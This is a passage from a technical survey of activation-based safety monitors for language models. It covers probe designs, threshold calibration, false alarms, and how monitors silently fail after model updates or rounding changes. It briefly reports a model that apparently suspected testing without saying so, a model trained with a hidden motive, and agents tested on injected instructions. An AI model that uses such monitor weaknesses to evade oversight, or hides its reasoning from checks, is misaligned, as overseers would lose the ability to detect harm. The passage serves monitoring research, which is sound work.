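TACIT also does not read the hidden states of the agent it monitors. Some test trajectories come from agents built on GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose hidden states Jiao and Anderson could not have used. TACIT is a text monitor that takes its verdict from the guard model's intermediate layers instead of generating it as text. Its success shows that a guard can represent a danger without reporting it, but does not show that an agent's own hidden states reveal its intentions. TACIT is also faster, taking 40 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 53 for AgentDoG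 and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which writes about 13 tokens per verdict.

### Polynomial probes

The simplest alternative to a linear boundary is a polynomial. In an earlier example, safe states lay at z = −1 and 1 along an axis and harmful ones at z = −5 and 5, so no single cut-off separated them. A squared term does separate them, since the score z² − 9 is −8 for both safe states and 16 for both harmful ones.

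Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend this to full hidden states. They average a prompt's hidden states over its tokens to get a vector z, then add terms of increasing degree to a linear probe:

score = b + w·z + (second-degree terms) + … + (fifth-degree terms)

A general second-degree term has a weight for every pair of entries. For gpt-oss-20b, whose hidden states have 2,880 entries, that would take about 8.3 million weights, and a third-degree term would take 24 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build the term of degree k from only 64 learned directions:

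λ₁(u₁·z)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·z)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)ᵏ

This projects z onto each direction, raises each result to the power k and takes a weighted sum. Each degree has its own directions and weights, which come to about 184,000 numbers per degree for gpt-oss-20b.

The polynomial classifier is trained one degree at a time, starting with the linear probe. Earlier weights stay fixed while training fits each higher-degree term, so the classifier still works if the calculation stops early. When Oldfield and colleagues trained all the degrees together, versions that stopped early were unreliable.

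This lets a monitor use more computation on difficult prompts. After each degree, it converts the score to a probability of harm and stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1. The table shows three invented prompts, with a rule that stops when the probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

| Prompt | After degree 1 | After degree 2 | After degree 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | – | – | harmful |
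| B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.92 | harmful |
| C | 0.05 | – | – | harmless |

Prompt B needs two extra terms and the others need none. If C is a well-disguised attack, the higher-degree terms cannot correct the misclassification because they are never evaluated. A probe-first cascade has the same weakness.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, which contains many adversarial prompts. The bilinear probe in the table uses only products of pairs of entries, and the neural-network probe is about the same size as the polynomial.

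| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial improved F1 by 0.04 to 1.35 points over the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% for particular categories of harm on some models, but the largest gain among many categories is probably partly due to chance. With early stopping, the polynomial often did about as well as the full version while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Accuracy sometimes fell as the degree rose.

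The shape of the decision boundary affects scores much less here than the change from training to test data. The linear probes scored 95 to 98 on prompts held out from the training set, 10 to 12 points higher than on the test set. The polynomial probe's score fell by about as much between the two sets.

Unlike a neural network, the polynomial also shows how much each pair of entries contributed to the score. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the score up to degree 2 was 18.11, and the most influential pairs each added about 0.005. This explanation is exact but not very useful, because the score depends on a very large number of small contributions.

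### A neural-network probe without a linear baseline

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used a much larger probe, a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters. It takes the last token's hidden state from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe on the same input would need 4,097 parameters. The neural network's F1 scores were 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0.

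Khatri and colleagues conclude that hidden states hold safety information in "linearly separable form", but their experiment doesn't test this, because a six-layer network can learn a curved boundary. Only the last layer is linear, and it receives 64 features that the earlier layers compute. Testing the claim would require training a linear probe on the same hidden states. If it did equally well, the extra layers would be unnecessary. The small gaps between linear and non-linear probes in Oldfield and colleagues' results suggest that a linear probe might come close, but those results come from other models and prompts.

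The comparison with text monitors is also loose, because Khatri and colleagues trained their own probe on examples from each benchmark but took the guard models' scores from other papers. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe scores 83.5, slightly above the 81.9 of WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, WildGuard leads with 84.4. The near-perfect WildJailbreak score covers only the dataset's plain prompts, because Khatri and colleagues left out the adversarial ones.

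### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what researchers thought to look for, and it needs labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects individual neurons without labels, using the passages that most activate each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

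Other methods translate hidden states into words, so nobody has to choose a category in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model is ready to put into words at an intermediate layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens in *Circuits Updates* by grouping similar hidden states and discarding the groups that gave poor results. The improved lens is still a single linear map at each layer.

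A natural language autoencoder describes a model's hidden state in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to write the description and the other to reconstruct the hidden state from it. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. It does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative during training.

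The method may detect things that a text monitor cannot. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the method's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. The low rate in real conversations makes it unlikely that the method produces descriptions of suspicion regardless of the input, though the style of test problems might still trigger them.

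In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. Although the auditor usually failed, this is stronger evidence than the suspicion rates because the researchers knew the right answer independently of the text.

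The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a phrase that never appeared in the conversation. People can check such details against the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes much more compute than a probe, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every hidden state it describes. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.

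## Thresholds, false alarms and model updates

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor in use needs a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. That threshold can produce too many false alarms or missed detections even when the probe still ranks examples well.

### Setting a threshold

Developers usually set the threshold with a calibration set of harmless prompts that were not in the probe's training data. They choose a target false-positive rate, such as 1%, score every prompt, and pick the lowest threshold that at most 1% of the scores reach. The threshold, which lies near the tenth-highest score in a set of 1,000 prompts, then stays fixed.

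This threshold is imprecise because about ten prompts determine it. Even if new traffic is exactly like the calibration set, the false-positive rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 calibration prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

A stricter approach requires 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the target. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest calibration set that makes this possible. If the threshold is the highest of m independent harmless scores, the chance that the true rate exceeds the target α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Bringing this chance below 5% requires 29 examples for a target of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Any valid threshold needs at least this many examples, but the resulting monitor may still catch very little.

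### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 100 of one million requests are unsafe, and a probe detects 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are real. The table shows other false-positive rates, with detection held at 90%.

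| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The lower rows are optimistic, because a higher threshold would also miss more unsafe requests.

A probe with a 1% false-positive rate can still be useful as the first stage of a cascade. If 100 of a million requests are unsafe and the probe catches 90 of them, it leaves about 10,000 flagged requests for the next stage to check. But a system that blocked every flagged request would turn away about 111 harmless requests for each unsafe one.

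### Why AUROC misses threshold failures

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but can push many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe scores with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if a model update changes all the scores but the threshold stays at 2.33.

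| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Unsafe prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 1 | 13.5% | 97% | 0.983 |

### Thresholds after real updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this failure in 16 public model updates. Many of the updates turned a base model, which continues text, into an instruct model, which is further trained to follow instructions. For each update, they trained linear probes for harmful prompts on the old model, set a threshold for 1% false positives, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to the new model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cells.

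The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The table shows some of these cells.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
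| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is 17 rather than 15 because it is the average of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed more.

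Among the million requests in the earlier example, a rate of 15.12% would produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. At the detection rates in the table, the probe would also detect more unsafe requests, but only about 40 more. After the same update, a probe at layer 16 flagged 48% of the harmless questions in XSTest that sound dangerous, up from 5.3%.

The update to Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite effect. False alarms nearly disappeared, but the probe missed almost two-thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter. Operators may take longer to notice this change, since it gives them no extra alarms to review.

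A check based on AUROC would have missed all 11 failures. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) treats a probe as degraded if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the 18 cells meets either condition. Updates sometimes damage the ranking too. In Duan's tests on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, caused such a drop in only 1.9% of cases, but fine-tuning a quantised model caused one in 54%. Across all updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile (57%) and probes for refusal the least (8%).

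Nine of the ten increases that Shire and Kim found came from updates that started from a base model. This does not show that such updates are riskier, because most of them used different prompt formats from the others. In most of them, the instruct model received raw text without the chat formatting it expects. The result also depends on which tokens the probe reads. For nine updates, eight of which started from instruction-tuned models, Shire and Kim also tried reading only the last formatting token, which changed the chosen layer too. Both increases in that group disappeared, and in one of those two updates and one other, the false-positive rate fell by at least half. All the models have at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

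In a more controlled comparison, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, once on ordinary Alpaca instructions and once on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. The safety training had moved harmless prompts towards the harmful end of the probe's direction. Each result comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that an update meant to make a model safer can disrupt its monitor more than an ordinary update does.

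### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim explain most of these failures with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model turns an old score x into

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Suppose the alarm threshold is −0.5, and an update changes the mean of harmless scores from −4 to −3 and their standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.8. A harmless prompt that used to score −1, below the threshold, now scores −3 + (−1 + 4) × 1.8/1.5 = 0.6 and raises an alarm. Applying the formula to every harmless prompt and taking the share of scores that reach the threshold gives the modelled false-positive rate.

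In 63 tests on nine updates, the modelled change in the rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a version that used only the mean. Many of the rates had barely changed, so they were easy to match. In the 22 tests where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full version was right 77% of the time and the mean-only version 41%. Changes in the spread of scores therefore matter as well as shifts in the mean. This method can explain the failures but cannot forecast them, because it needs scores from the updated language model.

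It does suggest a quick check that requires no harmful examples. Developers can run stored harmless prompts through the updated model, calculate the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and use a bell curve with those values to estimate how many harmless prompts will reach the threshold. Shire and Kim tested this on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. The AUROC check flagged 1.9% of the cases with a doubled or halved rate. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the bell curve, so most developers could use that count instead.

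### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to keep the probe and recalculate the threshold from the stored prompts' scores under the updated model. With 1,000 stored prompts, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cells where Shire and Kim tested it. It requires running the prompts through the updated model once, with no new labels. However, the developers must have kept the prompts themselves, and the prompts must still resemble the harmless traffic the monitor receives.

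Resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. After the update that caused the largest rise, the Mistral probe detected 79.1% of harmful prompts at the old threshold, but this was because it flagged far more prompts of all kinds. At the new threshold it detected 35.1%, slightly below the original 39.6%.

A repair that restores a probe's ranking of inputs can still leave its threshold wrong. Duan used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the updated model's hidden states back to the old model's. This method repaired all 111 degraded probes it was tried on, judged by a criterion based on AUROC. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map with the old threshold in 27 cases, including their own fine-tuning runs. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map, and in 13 with the other. A developer who repairs a probe this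 way still has to measure its false-positive rate.

### Numerical precision and hardware

Hidden states can change even when the weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The amount of rounding also depends on the number format. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds more coarsely than float16, which rounds more coarsely than the 32-bit float32.

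In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe scored the same examples under two configurations, which differed in batch size, number format or both. The table shows how often the probe's classification changed when the model had generated the same tokens in both runs and when it had not.

| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens |
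|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding alone hardly ever changed a verdict, but it occasionally changed which token the model chose next, and the two answers then diverged. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size led to a different token at position 20 in a quarter of examples. With float32, changing the batch size altered no generated token and none of 201,960 verdicts.

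Most of this variation doesn't show up in averages. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed, because about as many verdicts flipped one way as the other. The average change in AUROC was at most 0.0005. In practice, a reviewer who reruns a flagged conversation may get a different answer and a different verdict from the monitor. Saving the generated text and running it through the model instead of generating a new answer would avoid most of the discrepancy.

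The probes in this experiment detected positive film reviews and spam, and most examples were far from the decision boundary. Khatri expects safety probes with low false-positive rates to be more sensitive. The experiment also does not fully separate number format from hardware, because the two larger models needed a different GPU for float32. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of GPU, and the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. Hardware therefore seems a much smaller concern than a change of weights. The one exception is Gemma-3-4B, whose hidden states exceeded the largest number that float16 can store, which made most of them unusable.

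### What counts as one alarm for an agent

An agent may read tool results and choose new actions dozens of times during one task. A monitor that scores every step can raise a false alarm at every step. If each step has a false-positive rate of p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Steps in the task | 1% per step | 5% per step |
|---|---|---|
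| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Steps in the same task are usually related, so the real figure may be lower. If we don't know how closely they are related, we can say only that it is between p and np. Gao therefore recommends first deciding what one alarm requires, such as a person's time to review a task. If the task is the unit, developers should take the highest score from each safe task and calibrate on those scores.

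Gao applied this to AgentDojo, a test in which tool results contain injected instructions. The monitors used a Qwen2.5-7B agent's hidden states to predict whether it would carry out the instructions. The agent's behaviour was partly random, so each case included ten attempts. Any alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. One monitor, which averaged hidden states over the agent's input, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. At a threshold meant to produce false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

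A second monitor used only the last token of the input. Its threshold targeted a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it flagged safe attempts in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate this high would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks probably differed enough from the calibration tasks to invalidate the threshold. Each case also had ten attempts, which is a harsher test than a single run, so these rates do not predict ordinary use.

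Calibration failed earlier on a set of browser tasks because Gao had only 23 independent safe examples, too few for even a 10% false-positive target. The procedure therefore set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm, so its false-positive rate of zero was meaningless.

Two monitors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in how many cases they catch when their thresholds are set for few false alarms. In detecting high-stakes conversations, a monitor that combined hidden states with the words of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.940 for words alone. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the combined monitor caught 64% of the high-stakes conversations, while the word-based one caught 38%.

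### Relative representations

Replacing a model with an unrelated one is a larger change than updating it. The new hidden states may have a different length, and even if they do not, the old direction has no particular meaning among them. Relative representations avoid this by describing each hidden state through its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the angle between the hidden state of an input x and that of each anchor a₁ to a_k:

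r(x) = (angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k)))

Suppose one model represents an input as (2, 1) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the input and the anchors are 26.6° and 63.4°. A second model has the same arrangement rotated by 90°, so the input becomes (−1, 2) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The input's projection onto the old direction (0.6, 0.8) falls from 2.0 to 1.0, but the two angles are unchanged. A linear probe trained on the angles would therefore give the same score in both models.

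Real models are not exact rotations of each other, so this has to be tested empirically. Bakker and Louizos used 300 to 600 anchors and joined the hidden states from all layers before measuring the angles, so they did not need to match layers between models. The last column of the table shows results for probes trained on one model and applied to another without labels from the second.

| Task | Standard probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
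|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solutions, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |

In each group of tasks, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the anchored probes' AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.84, the margin above chance would fall from 0.40 to 0.34, which is 85% of the original margin.

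Some transfers failed completely. On TruthfulQA, every probe trained on another model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model worked well. For mathematics, probe transfer to gpt-oss-20b gave an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. Both models contained the information, but the transferred probes could not detect it. A developer without labelled examples from the new model could not directly tell that a transferred probe had failed.

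Anchors also help with ordinary model updates. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on refusals, standard probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while anchored probes lost 0.1 to 1.2. On the 3-billion-parameter version, standard probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points and anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2.

Transfer losses are larger at the false-positive rates where an alarm would operate. At a false-positive rate of 10%, anchored probes caught 82.0% of unsafe BeaverTails answers on their own model and 63.5% after transfer. Bakker and Louizos measured detection at exactly 10% false positives on the test data, so the 63.5% result depends on having the correct threshold for the new model. Anyone transferring a probe this way would still need to calibrate its threshold on harmless prompts in the new model.

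### Rules fixed at zero

Subtracting a threshold from every score moves the threshold to zero, so each threshold in Shire and Kim's experiments is equivalent to a sign rule. That rule would have produced the same 15.12% false-positive rate after the Mistral update. Fixing the threshold at zero means developers don't have to choose a number, but harmless prompts can still cross it when the model changes.

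A small shift after a model update might push many more harmless prompts below a fixed cut-off, such as the −0.10 that Lin and colleagues use in NeuroArmor. Suppose the projections of harmless prompts have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so that about 0.1% fall below −0.10. If an update lowers the mean to −0.02, the share rises to 5.5%. The rule also requires a projection gap, which offers some protection because a shared shift doesn't change the gap. However, the required gap is small enough that many harmless prompts could still meet both conditions.

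How well re-centring the hidden states repairs a sign rule after a model update depends on which prompts supply the new mean. Shire and Kim recalculated the mean and standard deviation of each hidden-state entry and kept the old threshold. The false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target when they used the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful, but 4.7 to 24 times its target when they used traffic that was 99% harmless. In eight of nine cases, using that traffic was worse than making no repair. The original zero point lay between the harmless and harmful averages, so subtracting the mean of mostly harmless traffic moved ordinary prompts up to that point, much closer to the threshold.

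For a router that uses the sign of a projection, developers can do an equivalent check by counting how many stored harmless prompts go to each action before and after every update. If too many now go to refusal, they can use those prompts' scores to choose a new cut-off, which may not be zero. They also need labelled harmful prompts, because a cut-off that gives the right number of false alarms may still let most attacks through.
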